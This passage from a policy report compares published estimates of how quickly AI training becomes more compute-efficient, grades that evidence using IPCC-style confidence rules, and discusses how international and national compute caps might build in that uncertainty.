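| Ho and colleagues, preprint | 2.7 | 8.4 months | 1.8–6.3 (95%) | 2012–2023 | Training compute for a fixed perplexity, before fine-tuning |
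| Ho and colleagues, conference version | 3.0 | 7.5 months | 1.5–64 (90%) | 2012–2023 | The same, combining several statistical models |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, most capable models | 6 | 4.6 months | 1–50 (range) | Up to 2025 | Training compute for a fixed capability across benchmarks |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, best methods | 9 | 3.8 months | 3–40 (range) | Up to 2025 | The same, following the most efficient models |
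| MIRI, weighted average | about 60 | 2.0 months | none given | 2023–2025 | Catch-up in training compute |
| MIRI, median | 16 | 3.0 months | none given | 2023–2025 | Catch-up in training compute |
| MIRI, forecast | 20 | 2.8 months | 2–200 (80%) | 2026 | Catch-up in training compute |
| Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues | 3.2 | 7.1 months | 1.5–6.8 (90%) | 2024–2025 | Cost of running open-weight models, adjusted for hardware |
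| Epoch AI, best guess | 10 | 3.6 months | 2–50 (80%) | Early 2026 | All training compute |

The widths of these intervals aren't directly comparable because they reflect different kinds of uncertainty. The preprint's interval assumes that one statistical formula is correct, while the conference version allows for several. The range of 1 to 50 combines results from three generations of Llama, and the two 80% intervals are personal judgements. The price study has one of the narrowest intervals, but it leaves out uncertainty about whether running costs are a good guide to training compute.

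The estimates also share much of their data. Epoch AI's staff produced both sets of estimates by Ho and his co-authors, MIRI used Epoch AI's figures for training compute, and the price study used Epoch AI's benchmark results. An error in that data could affect several rows of the table. Early versions of Scher's analysis gave about 200× per year, until he found that Epoch AI's database had the wrong training compute for a couple of models.

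## Estimates from controlled training experiments

Researchers can also measure algorithmic efficiency by experiment, without having to estimate how much of an improvement came from extra compute. They train one model with an innovation and one without it, on the same data, and compare how much compute each needs to reach the same loss. If the older method needs 3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP and the newer one 10¹⁵, the innovation has made training three times as efficient.

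In November 2025, Gundlach and colleagues used controlled training experiments to check the 22,000-fold efficiency gain implied by Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate. With small models, they reproduced only a tiny part of it. Most of the rest seems to come from the transformer, whose advantage over older designs grows with the size of the training run. If so, efficiency has improved at very different rates for small and large runs.

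### Removing one innovation at a time

Gundlach and colleagues ran ablations on a transformer that used recent methods and had 3.6 million parameters, tiny by current standards. In each ablation, they swapped one component for an older version, retuned the learning rate (how far each training step changes the model) and trained the model again. They compared the versions at a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all of them could reach.

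| Newer component | What it replaced | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling signals before each layer (pre-RMSNorm) | Rescaling them afterwards | 1.87× |
| AdamW, which adapts the step size for each parameter | Plain gradient descent | 1.67× |
| Rotary encoding of word positions | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU | 1.17× |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | Older schedules | under 1.05× |

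These gains overlap. When Gundlach and colleagues put back four older components at once to approximate the original 2017 transformer, multiplying the separate gains predicted a 3.55-fold loss of efficiency, but the measured loss was 1.33-fold. They compare this to a Model T engine, which would run worse in a modern car than in a Model T. A review body that multiplied the gains reported in separate papers would therefore probably overestimate the total.

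They also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM (long short-term memory network), the design that transformers replaced. The transformer was 6 to 8 times as efficient, depending on how they fitted the curves. Other researchers' results suggested further gains of about 3 times from better datasets, 1.6 times from better ways of splitting text into pieces, and at most 2 times from "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of the network for each piece of text. Together these gains came to about 60 times, which left a factor of more than 350 unaccounted for.

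### What happened in larger runs

Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and transformers at eight sizes, up to 11 million parameters for the LSTMs and 29 million for the transformers. The transformer's advantage in compute efficiency was about 6 times at a loss of 5.3 and 26 times at a lower loss of 4.4. Epoch AI puts the corresponding compute at about 10¹⁵ and 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. The efficiency gap between the 2017-style and modern transformers hardly changed with scale.

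Gundlach and colleagues extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for the largest runs of 2023, and got a 725-fold advantage. Until 2022, many developers followed advice that put too much of any increase in compute into bigger models and too little into more training text. The researchers calculated, without training any models, that correcting this gave a further 3.7-fold gain by 2023. Everything else contributed a factor of 2.6. Multiplying the three factors before rounding them this far gives 6,930.

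That total appears in the abstract of the version presented at the 2026 ICML, a machine-learning conference. The abstract of the November 2026 revision says only that the experiments and other estimates account for "the majority" of the gains. This is true on a logarithmic scale, the natural one for factors that multiply, where 6,930 is 88% of the way to 22,000, but on a linear scale 6,930 is less than a third of 22,000.

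The comparison also somewhat understates the unexplained factor because the two gains cover different periods. The 6,930-fold gain over 11 years is equivalent to a factor of 2.23 per year. At the factor of 2.83 per year that Ho and colleagues estimated, efficiency would rise 22,000-fold in under 10 years and about 93,000-fold in 11. Over the same period, the unexplained factor is therefore nearer 13 than 3.

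### How a gain can depend on scale

As a hypothetical example, suppose the part of the loss that training can remove falls in proportion to *C*^(−0.06) with an older method and *C*^(−0.09) with a newer one, where *C* is training compute, and that both methods do equally well at 10¹⁵ FLOP. If the newer method uses *x* times 10¹⁵ FLOP, the older one needs *x*^1.5 times 10¹⁵ FLOP to match it, because 0.09/0.06 = 1.5. The newer method is then *x*^0.5 times as efficient.

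| Compute with newer method (FLOP) | Compute needed with older method (FLOP) | Efficiency ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁵ | 1 |
| 10¹⁷ | 10¹⁸ | 10 |
| 10¹⁹ | 10²¹ | 100 |
| 10²¹ | 10²⁴ | 1,000 |
| 10²³ | 10²⁷ | 10,000 |

If nobody invented anything else, a researcher who compared each year's largest model with the older method would still report that efficiency was doubling every year. Gundlach and colleagues use a growth rate of 4.2 times a year for compute in the largest training runs. The gain from the newer method grows with the square root of compute, and √4.2 is about 2. A university that always trained at 10¹⁹ FLOP would gain a factor of 100 when it switched methods and nothing after that. Anyone who used the newer method as the reference would find no progress.

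Gundlach and colleagues give a similar example with real designs. A series of ever larger transformers with mixture of experts improves by 63% a year relative to LSTMs and by 0% relative to ordinary transformers. The 0% figure depends on their assumption that mixture of experts saves a factor of 2 at every scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two other studies, one with a saving of 7 times at 10²² FLOP and the other with 20 times at 10²⁰ FLOP. Their estimates differ, but in both studies the saving grows with compute.

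Extending the curves is risky because a small change in slope can greatly change the result. In the invented example, if the newer method's slope were 0.10 instead of 0.09, its advantage at 10²³ FLOP would be about 215,000 times instead of 10,000. Gundlach and colleagues measured a transformer slope of 0.094, while an influential 2022 study got 0.154 with different data and a different way of splitting text.

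Anson Ho, the first author of the 2024 estimate, accepts in his essay for Epoch AI that scale dependence is important, but objects that the LSTM runs stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP, while the conclusions extend to 10²³. LSTMs may also have been at a disadvantage, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and have published little on scaling LSTMs. In one test, Gundlach and colleagues improved an LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9 just by switching off dropout, which disables random parts of a network during training. They acknowledge that better settings might narrow the gap or change its slope.

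### Lowering a cap below the frontier

If efficiency gains depend on scale, governments lowering a compute cap need to know the yearly factor *g* for runs near that cap. The draft agreement's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP is about a hundredth of today's largest training runs, which Forethought estimates at around 10²⁶ FLOP.

From 2017 to 2025, the estimated efficiency gain over LSTMs was 21,400-fold at the frontier but 155-fold for runs held at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Forethought converts these gains into halving times of about 7 and 13 months. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), spreads the same 155-fold gain over 2012 to 2023 and gets 1.58 times a year, a halving time of about 18 months. Most of that gain came from the single switch to transformers, so the yearly rate depends heavily on which years are included.

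If governments divided a cap by 2.23 each year while efficiency near the cap grew only 1.58-fold a year, after three years the cap would be just over a third of the level they intended. Forethought argues that a fixed cap would last longer than the usual figure of threefold annual growth suggests, and that there is less need to ban algorithmic research alongside it.

That conclusion is plausible, but it extrapolates far beyond the evidence, because runs of 10¹⁸ FLOP are a million times smaller than the proposed cap. Developers have already switched to transformers, and they could use everything they have since learned from larger models in runs below the cap. Forethought also accepts that different improvements may become available at each level of compute, which makes past progress a poorer guide.

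A cap on compute might slow the search for new methods. According to Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, the improvements that help most at scale need the most compute to find and test. A researcher limited to small runs might reject a design that would be far better in large ones. But a cap would not slow the search for methods that work well in small runs.

### Evidence from speed contests

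Contestants in the NanoGPT speedrun, which began in 2024, try to train a language model of about 124 million parameters to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight H100s. They document the design and training curve of every record, so outsiders can see what changed.

Wall-clock time, the time a run takes from start to finish, is a poor measure of training compute. It can fall because chips spend less time idle or use less precise arithmetic, even if the number of operations stays the same. Such gains do not allow more training under a cap set in FLOP. Gundlach therefore used AI tools to estimate how many operations each record run needed. Savings in FLOP explained nearly all the speed-up, and everything else contributed a factor of about 1.1 over the whole contest.

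The contest began with code that already used the chips well, so the other gains may have been larger earlier. Gundlach compared the cost of training the largest GPT-2 in 2019 with that of a 2024 replication. Cheaper chips and fewer operations accounted for all but a factor of a little over 2. His inputs were so uncertain that the true factor could be negligible or quite large.

Gundlach estimates that FLOP efficiency improved by a factor of 1.61 a year. He spreads a total gain of about 30 times over the seven years since GPT-2 came out, because the contest began with a GPT-2-style model. The contestants achieved that gain in only about two years, which would imply a factor of more than 5 a year. Some of their gain presumably came from adopting ideas that other researchers had already published, so neither rate is obviously the right one.

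Gundlach notes that the speedrun rate of 1.61 is "suspiciously close" to the 1.58 from his group's experiments. The two agree less closely over the years both cover, 2019 to 2023, for which the experiments predict a total gain of 2.85 times and the speedrun rate implies 6.77 times. Gundlach suspects that some speedrun tricks would not work in larger models, but also that the experiments missed some innovations.

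The contest's rules fix the data, the approximate model size and the target loss, so contestants have an incentive to find tricks that suit that one task. Its founder has said that some of the improvements are unlikely to scale. But gains were similar in a second contest with larger models, and only slightly bigger for the small models. Most everyday improvements therefore do not seem to show the scale dependence seen with LSTMs.

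### Byrnes's objection to the matching rates

Steven Byrnes argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that the rates from the 2024 training study, the price study and Dario Amodei's guess are similar by coincidence. He thinks the 2024 rate largely reflects two one-off changes, the transformer and a better division of compute between model size and data, whose benefits grew with the size of training runs. He accepts the price study's rate for running costs, but attributes most of it to distillation, in which small, cheap models learn from the largest models and so improve as those models do.

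Amodei guessed that efficiency was rising about 4-fold a year. Byrnes suspects this counts some gains twice. Suppose a company buys more chips, and problems connecting them cut the share of their capacity it can use from 60% to 40%. Its engineers then restore it to 60%. If the company counts this as a 1.5-fold efficiency gain and also counts the full capacity of the new chips, it has counted the engineers' work twice.

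Byrnes estimates that, apart from the two one-off changes, improvements to the core training method since 2018 have raised efficiency less than tenfold in total, or about 30% a year. He checked whether this was plausible using nanochat, a 2026 model that matched GPT-2 and cost about $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. He could account for the 600-fold saving as the product of a 6-fold gain from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from better training methods, 2.5-fold from using the hardware better and 8-fold from better data. He chose those factors to fit the total, so they show only that his account is possible.

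Readers raised several objections:

- One pointed out that the 2024 study included many models of different sizes and dates after 2018, so its method could in principle separate time from compute, though with very noisy results.
- Another listed 15 recent techniques that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested. One of the paper's authors replied that these fell outside the period they were studying, which ended in mid-2023. Byrnes raised his own estimate from 3–5 times to 10.
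- A third thought that reasoning training should count as an efficiency gain, because it lets a smaller model match a larger one that lacks it.

The last objection is strong when applied to a cap. Byrnes was explaining rates for particular kinds of progress, and he treats reasoning training as important but hard to express as efficiency. Governments would have to count anything that let developers reach a dangerous capability with less training compute. Byrnes does not show that the total rate of such progress is low, and he says that he has never trained a language model and that he wrote the post quickly.

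### Data and post-training

Experiments can show which change caused a gain, which lists of published models rarely can. But they cover only the changes researchers choose to test, and Gundlach and colleagues did not test better data. Perplexity depends on the text used to measure it, so it is hard to use for comparing datasets.

*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) describes an experiment that separated the effects of data from those of model design. It paired model recipes from GPT-2 to OLMo-2 with datasets ranging from about 9 billion tokens (pieces of text) of web pages linked from Reddit to much larger, carefully filtered collections. Most of the improvement came from the data. The experiment was fairly small and left out post-training, according to OODA Loop's *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, and the paper calls it naive to conclude that the model work mattered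 much less.

Gundlach thinks how developers use data matters more than its quality. A replication of the smallest GPT-2 matched its score on one benchmark with about a tenth of the training text, but the original had probably trained on the same text many times. He guesses that better quality gave a gain of 2 to 4 times at a fixed dataset size. Gains from data may also shrink in larger training runs. Forethought cites a study in which filtering improved results at low compute but worsened them once there was enough compute to use all the text.

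There is even less evidence on post-training, which includes reasoning training. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models improved performance as much as increasing pretraining compute about tenfold. Forethought thinks the gain probably grows with scale, because training can only reinforce solutions that a model sometimes finds, and small models seldom find them. Nobody has published a curve relating this gain to compute.

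Ho would like to see larger experiments that also cover data and post-training. Some of these would be very expensive. If the extrapolation for LSTMs is right, an LSTM would need about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to match a transformer trained with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which is nine times the draft agreement's cap. A review body working under that cap could compare the two designs only in smaller runs and would still have to extrapolate.

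## Grading the efficiency evidence by IPCC rules

Neither of the two main international assessments of AI grades the evidence on algorithmic efficiency. One gives a range without a confidence level, and the other gives no figure. Applying the IPCC's rules to the available studies gives very high confidence that the compute requirement is falling and medium confidence that it at least halves each year. The studies do not support a single best estimate of the current rate.

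### What AI assessments do now

The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members the General Assembly appointed in February 2026, published its *Preliminary Report* that July. The report does not define a scale of certainty or explain how the panel weighed evidence, and it uses words such as "likely" without attaching probabilities. It charts how fast AI capabilities have risen, but those trends combine extra compute with better methods, and it gives no separate rate for algorithmic efficiency. It also lists seven topics as examples of where the evidence is too thin for confident conclusions, and efficiency is not among them.

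The panel's mandate is to document disagreement as well as consensus, but for most findings it gives readers only a general disclaimer that members broadly agree and need not endorse every point. It does better in the pages on economics, where it presents growth forecasts that differ by an order of magnitude and explains that most of the disagreement in one survey was about how labour markets would absorb AI rather than whether AI would advance. Estimates of algorithmic efficiency differ by as much and would benefit from the same treatment.

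Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, called on the panel to publish its method for assessing evidence, its threshold for consensus and its way of handling minority views. They also asked for calibrated language that shows how strong the evidence is for each position. Dignum served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, so she is unlikely to be hostile to the idea of one. The panel's members had about three months between their first meeting and the preliminary report. Their first comprehensive report is due in 2027 (United Nations, 2026), which leaves time to adopt a method.

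Any such method would have to cover essays, blog posts and price lists, where much of the evidence on algorithmic efficiency appears. Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues (2025) argue in *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* that science panels need new ways to handle evidence from companies and communities as well as universities. A panel could still judge the quality of the efficiency evidence as the IPCC does, but members would often have to check the data and code themselves because no journal had done so.

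The *International AI Safety Report 2026* does give a figure. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to advise on the report, but its writers had full discretion over the text. Its introduction and description of the writing process define no certainty scale. The report records disagreement in plain phrases such as "experts disagree", lists evidence gaps, and sometimes quotes other people's probabilities. For example, it cites a pilot study in which AI forecasting experts gave a 20% chance that six years of AI progress would happen in two during the next few years, while skilled general forecasters gave 8%.

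The writers use the same range for algorithmic efficiency, 2 to 6 times a year, for three different things: the gain developers have achieved, the gain projected for the coming years, and the rates consistent with studies, around a central value of 3. An interval around a past average describes how well researchers know that average. It doesn't mean that the gain varied between 2 and 6, or that it will stay in that range.

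The paper also states that progress at the upper bound could cut the compute needed for equivalent capabilities 10- to 100-fold by 2030. But a sixfold gain each year for four years multiplies to about 1,300-fold, and a 10- to 100-fold gain over the same period requires only 1.8- to 3.2-fold a year. A traceable account might have prevented this mistake, because someone would have had to write out the calculation.

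The previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), described a tenfold gain every two to five years, or 1.6 to 3.2 times a year, and also gave a figure of 3 times a year. The top of the range nearly doubled between editions, but the 2026 edition's list of updates on future capabilities doesn't include this change. The older range also covered image classification and game-playing, so the change may reflect a different definition more than new evidence.

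Other policy work leaves out the range. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes a threefold improvement each year to calculate that a model needing 10,000 H100s in 2022 would need about 1,000 in 2024. With the interval from Ho and colleagues' preprint, the answer could be anywhere from about 250 to 3,100.

### Four claims and their grades

The grades in the table are an exercise. No panel has assigned them, and specialists could reasonably choose others.

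In this section, the compute requirement is the least training compute, counting every stage of training, with which any developer can reach a fixed level of performance. The definition allows developers to learn from an existing model, because a cap on single models would also allow it. Few studies measure exactly this quantity, which lowers some of the grades.

| Claim | Evidence | Agreement | Criterion | Wording |
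|---|---|---|---|---|
| The requirement is falling | Robust | High | B (direction) | The compute requirement is falling (very high confidence). |
| It falls at least twofold a year | Medium | Medium | D (range) | From 2023 to 2025, the compute requirement fell at least twofold a year (medium confidence). |
| The central rate is about threefold | Medium | Low | C (order of magnitude) | From 2012 to 2023, the compute needed for a fixed perplexity fell roughly threefold a year (low confidence). The methods do not agree on a best estimate for later years. |
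| The rate could exceed twentyfold | Limited | Low | A (ambiguous or poorly understood) | The compute needed to match an existing model may fall more than twentyfold a year (limited evidence, low agreement). |

Each finding also needs a traceable account, kept short here.

**The compute requirement is falling.** Statistical studies of published models, controlled experiments and the NanoGPT speedrun all show a fall. Outside language, the compute needed to reach a set level of image classification performance fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, according to the *International AI Safety Report* of 2025. Even Steven Byrnes, who thinks people exaggerate the rate, accepts that core training methods have improved by about 30% a year.

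Criterion B requires authors to consider whether the change could go the other way. One version of the price study found that efficiency got slightly worse, changing by a factor of 0.85 a year, but it averaged over all open-weight models, including poor ones. The minimum compute needed can hardly rise, because developers can keep using an older method if the new ones are worse. It could rise if they lost access to something, such as a dataset that its owners withdrew. Authors could therefore state the past fall as fact and grade only the claim that it is continuing.

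Medium confidence seems fair for the claim that algorithmic efficiency improves **at least twofold a year**. Evidence and agreement are both medium, a combination for which the IPCC's instructions set no confidence level. Most central estimates are above 2, including estimates of 6, 10 and 16 times a year for recent years that try to count more than the first stage of training. The main exceptions are Gundlach and colleagues' rate of 1.58 for small runs, the speedrun's 1.61 and Byrnes's 1.3. All three leave out some sources of progress, but the first two come from experiments, which show more directly what caused a gain.

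The finding has a lower limit but no upper one, so it fits criterion D, which requires an explanation of that limit. The explanation here is weak because 2 is a convenient round number and the slower estimates are not far below it.

The estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves about threefold a year has less support than its repetition suggests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* both take it from work published in 2024, so they add no evidence. The price study's figure of 3.2 comes from an independent method but measures the cost of running models. The training experiments account for gains of 2.23 times a year in the largest runs, for the period and the perplexity tests that Ho and colleagues studied.

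Threefold growth a year is therefore a reasonable order-of-magnitude estimate for 2012 to 2023, meaning a factor of a few rather than tens. Under criterion C, authors should also grade any assumption that strongly affects the result. This estimate assumes that efficiency rises equally fast at every size of training run, which deserves low confidence given the LSTM experiments. The IPCC reserves low-confidence findings for matters of major concern, and this one qualifies because governments will see the threefold figure in nearly every paper on the subject.

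The claim that efficiency could improve more than twentyfold a year is almost impossible to refute because of the word "could", so the first step is to estimate how probable such a rate is. Epoch AI's best guess is 10 times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. If the uncertainty follows a normal curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance of a rate above 20 is about 29%. Scher's forecast for catch-up progress is centred on 20, which implies a chance of about 50%. On the IPCC's scale, the first would be "unlikely" and the second "about as likely as not".

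MIRI's higher average of 57 adds little support because it depends heavily on six models. With limited evidence and low agreement, authors following the rules should rate the finding only on evidence and agreement. They should still report it, because fast progress is the outcome that would most damage a cap.

### Why a 90% interval is not automatically "very likely"

The price study's estimate of 3.2 times a year has a 90% interval of 1.5 to 6.8. The IPCC defines "very likely" as a probability of 90–100%, but it would be hasty to write on that basis that algorithmic efficiency very likely rises by a factor of 1.5 to 6.8 a year.

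The interval accounts for scatter among the models Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues chose, but not for uncertainty about which models to include. When they included all the open-weight models, the central estimate moved to 0.85, well below the bottom of the interval. A range that should miss the true value only one time in ten therefore excluded the estimate from one other selection of models. The sentence would also present a finding about the cost of running models as a finding about training.

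The IPCC faced a similar problem in 2013 and called a 90% range from climate models only "likely". The same step would not be enough here, because a likelihood term normally requires high confidence in the evidence. Climate scientists could test their models against well-understood physics and long records, but nobody has comparable grounds for thinking that what the price study leaves out is small. At most, a panel could report the range with a confidence level and state clearly that it concerns running costs.

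Epoch AI's interval of 2 to 50 already allows for doubts about the methods, but it is one person's judgement. Anson Ho gave it an 80% probability, which falls within the IPCC's range for "likely". A panel could ask each member to write down such an interval before the discussion, then explain in the traceable account how it combined them.

### The case for different grades

The grade most open to dispute is medium confidence in a fall of at least twofold a year.

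A stricter team would lower it to low confidence. The high estimates share much of their data, so five of them may amount to two or three independent studies. They also concern leading models, and today's largest runs are about a hundred times the proposed cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, so this team would say that nobody has measured progress near the cap. The only experiments that hold the size of the run fixed gave an estimate of 1.58 times a year, and most of that came from the switch to transformers, which developers can make only once.

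A more generous team would raise confidence in the finding to high, and could then consider calling it "likely". The experiments behind the 1.58 estimate did not test better data or post-training, which together would have to add only 27% a year to bring it up to 2. Other experiments suggest that most of the improvement in pre-training came from data, and reasoning training has raised performance a good deal since 2023. The true rate could be below 2 only if nearly every recent study overestimated it.

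The generous case is the better one if the finding covers everything a developer can do to save training compute. Its weak points are that the missing 27% is inferred and that some gains from data seem to shrink as runs get larger. A few expensive training experiments near the cap, using old and new data, could settle the matter. Until someone runs them, medium confidence is easier to defend. A team writing only about small runs with fixed data should choose the stricter grade.

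Readers could also challenge the decision to give no best estimate for the years after 2023. The reason for giving none is that any average would mix different quantities. With central estimates of 3, 3.2, 6, 10 and 16, the geometric mean is about 6. It rises to 8 if MIRI's weighted average of 57 replaces its median of 16. No researcher has measured what either number describes, but delegates would soon treat either one as the accepted rate. The IPCC had a similar reason for giving no best estimate of climate sensitivity in 2013.

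But governments can't calculate a cap without a number. If the scientists offer none, delegates will probably use 3, because they have seen it most often, or the middle of the range they are given. A review body could avoid both problems by giving a separate best estimate for each definition, such as 3 for perplexity from 2012 to 2023 and 16 for catch-up from 2023 to 2025. It would then have to tell governments which estimate applies to the cap.

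### Disagreements about definitions and about evidence

Much of the spread in Barnett's range of 3 to 60 times a year comes from studies measuring different things, so Ho and colleagues' figure of about 3 and MIRI's median of 16 could both be right. Ho and colleagues' figure covers progress in the first stage of training up to 2023, measured by perplexity. MIRI's covers progress since 2023, measured by benchmark scores, and includes gains from post-training and from learning from other models.

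MIRI's weighted average of 57 and its median of 16 use the same data and definition, and differ because Scher combined the results differently. On a logarithmic scale, the step from 3 to 16 makes up about 57% of the distance from 3 to 57. Different definitions and dates can explain at most that share of the range, and the choice of average accounts for the rest.

The gap between Gundlach and colleagues' rates of 2.23 and 1.58 also comes from definition, since one rate is for the largest runs and the other is for runs held at a small size. A review body could resolve such differences by stating the run size, test and period in every finding.

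The remaining disagreements are about evidence, so reducing them requires new measurements rather than better labels. Ho and colleagues' study implies a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency by 2023, while Gundlach and colleagues can account for a 6,930-fold gain, which leaves a factor of at least 3 unexplained. In the benchmark study, the same method gave a much higher rate for one generation of Llama than for the other two. Researchers also disagree about how much recent techniques help in larger runs.

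### If the agreement also restricts research

All of these rates come from years when researchers were free to look for better methods. An agreement that caps training runs might also restrict that research, and the future rate would then depend partly on the agreement. IPCC authors deal with a similar dependence by projecting warming separately for each emissions scenario.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, by Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI, gives a way to estimate the effect. Tadepalli assumes that progress depends on research effort and that ideas get harder to find:

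d*A*/d*t* = *δR*^*λ* *A*^(1−*β*)

*A* is the level of AI technology, *R* is research effort and *δ* is a constant. *λ* is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work, and a larger *β* means that new ideas get harder to find more quickly. Algorithmic efficiency rises with *A*. His central estimate is that each doubling of all the research done so far produces 1.07 doublings of efficiency, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. If researchers never duplicate work (*λ* = 1), efficiency grows by the factor

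(*S*ₜ/*S*₀)^*r*

where *S*₀ is all the research done before the agreement, *S*ₜ is the total *t* years later and *r* is the number of doublings.

Suppose research effort had been doubling every year before the agreement and *r* is 1. The table shows what would happen over the next three years and how far governments would need to lower a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP to keep effective compute constant.

| Research effort after the agreement | Gain in efficiency after 3 years | Matching cap (FLOP) |
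|---|---|---|
| Keeps doubling every year | 8× | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| Stays at its level when the agreement starts | 3.1× | 3.2 × 10²³ |
| Falls to a tenth of that level | 1.2× | 8.3 × 10²³ |

Even freezing research at its current level would slow progress a good deal, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. With *r* at the ends of Tadepalli's interval, the gain in the middle row would be 1.7 or 17 instead of 3.1. He also built his model to answer a different question, whether AI could speed up its own development, and took his rates of efficiency progress from the existing literature.

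No government has tried restricting research on AI efficiency, so the evidence is theoretical. A fair grade would be medium confidence that such a restriction slows the fall in the compute requirement, with no estimate of how much.

Two things could offset the restriction. First, AI systems can do part of the research themselves, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that this could make progress faster than it is now. The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites a report that AI developers already use AI to generate 75% of their new code. A limit on the number of human researchers might then have little effect. Second, some developers need up to 61 times as much compute as others for the same capability, so the less efficient ones could keep improving for years by copying methods others have already found.

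Restrictions would also make progress harder to measure, because developers would publish fewer models and methods, and anyone doing forbidden research would hide it. A review body might see fewer gains and conclude that progress had slowed when it had only become less visible. The body should therefore grade the rate of progress under free research and the effect of the restrictions as separate findings. If it published only a combined rate, a government could oppose lowering the cap by claiming that the restrictions were working, and nobody could check that claim separately.

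## Ways to write uncertainty into a cap

The compute thresholds in European law, Californian law and MIRI's draft treaty are single numbers, with no confidence level or range. All three texts deal with algorithmic progress in a separate clause about changing the number later. Governments could instead write their uncertainty about the yearly factor *g* into the cap itself, in several ways.

### Thresholds already in law

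Under the EU's AI Act, officials presume that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train it. The European Commission must amend that figure when developments such as algorithmic improvements make it necessary, so that it reflects the state of the art. A recital reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya calls it an "initial threshold". The July 2026 version, in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, still has the original number. About 30 models had passed it by 2025, according to MIRI's *Summary* of its draft treaty.

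The Act doesn't specify whether the threshold should go up or down. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, but the largest training runs keep growing, so the Commission would raise the threshold if it wanted to cover only the most advanced models.

Developers can contest the presumption of systemic risk by showing from a model's capabilities that it poses none, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). An inaccurate threshold then does less harm, because officials can correct errors one model at a time. A cap on training couldn't work this way because it applies before the model exists, when the developer has no capabilities to show.

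California's threshold is 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definition to cover models at the frontier of AI development. Updates will probably raise the threshold over time, whereas a cap has to come down. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, an earlier draft let the Attorney General rewrite the definitions, but the final law leaves that to the Legislature.

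The full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), also requires the department to consider whether developers can tell before training if the law covers them, whether the answer is simple to work out, and whether outsiders can verify it. These are good tests of whether anyone could enforce a cap.

### The margin in the draft treaty

The draft treaty caps training at 10²⁴ FLOP, provides for monitoring of runs above 10²² FLOP, and limits further training of models that predate the agreement to 10²³ FLOP. Between 50 and 100 of those models had used more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and anyone can download many of them. Scher and colleagues call their numbers best guesses that need further study.

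MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* argues for a low cap because nobody knows how much compute it takes to train a dangerous model. Developers can predict some results of larger runs from smaller ones, but only if methods and data stay the same. MIRI compares the situation to driving in fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right response is to brake hard.

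The comparison supports caution but doesn't determine how much, and it could equally justify a cap of 10²³ or 10²² FLOP. MIRI also gives reasons for a higher cap. Large training runs are easier to detect, and too low a cap would deny people a great deal of useful AI.

Part of the margin is for algorithmic progress. Since the cap is about a hundredth of today's largest runs, developers working at the cap could match today's largest models in about four years if *g* is 3 at every scale, two years if it is 10, and just over one if it is 60. MIRI expects the agreement to take one or two years to come into force, so progress at tenfold a year could use up the margin before the cap applied. The cap might still be useful, since MIRI believed that the frontier models of the time were not yet dangerous in the relevant sense.

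The technical body can test models trained in the monitored band and use the results to propose a new cap at any time. The parties also review the whole agreement every three years. Changing the cap requires a unanimous vote of the Executive Council, which Scher and colleagues argue lets the thresholds withstand short-term pressure to relax them. The rule does protect against a formal increase, but it also lets a single member loosen the cap in effect by vetoing a reduction. A treaty could prevent this by lowering the cap automatically each year unless the council agreed unanimously to keep it.

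### A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP after one year

Reducing the cap automatically would still require choosing a rate. The table shows what a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would become after one year at rates from the published estimates. The first three rows use the two versions of Ho and colleagues' 2024 study, and the last uses MIRI's forecast of catch-up progress.

| Assumed rate | Cap after one year (FLOP) | Highest cap divided by lowest |
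|---|---|---|
| Halving every 8 months | 3.5 × 10²³ | – |
| Halving every 5 to 14 months | 1.9 × 10²³ to 5.5 × 10²³ | 3 |
| Halving every 2 to 22 months | 1.6 × 10²² to 6.9 × 10²³ | 44 |
| 2 to 200 times a year | 5 × 10²¹ to 5 × 10²³ | 100 |

After two years without a new measurement, the factor of 44 would grow to about 1,900. The low end of the last row is already below the draft treaty's monitoring threshold. An unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s could reach it in under four days at its rated speed, so people could easily break such a cap in secret.

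### Five formats

The hypothetical wordings below describe the cap after one year. They use Epoch AI's best guess of 10 for *g*, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. A cap is "low enough" if it keeps effective compute at or below the level governments agreed on at the start.

| Format | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| Bare number | No training run may use more than 10²³ FLOP. |
| Number with a confidence level | No training run may use more than 10²³ FLOP (medium confidence). |
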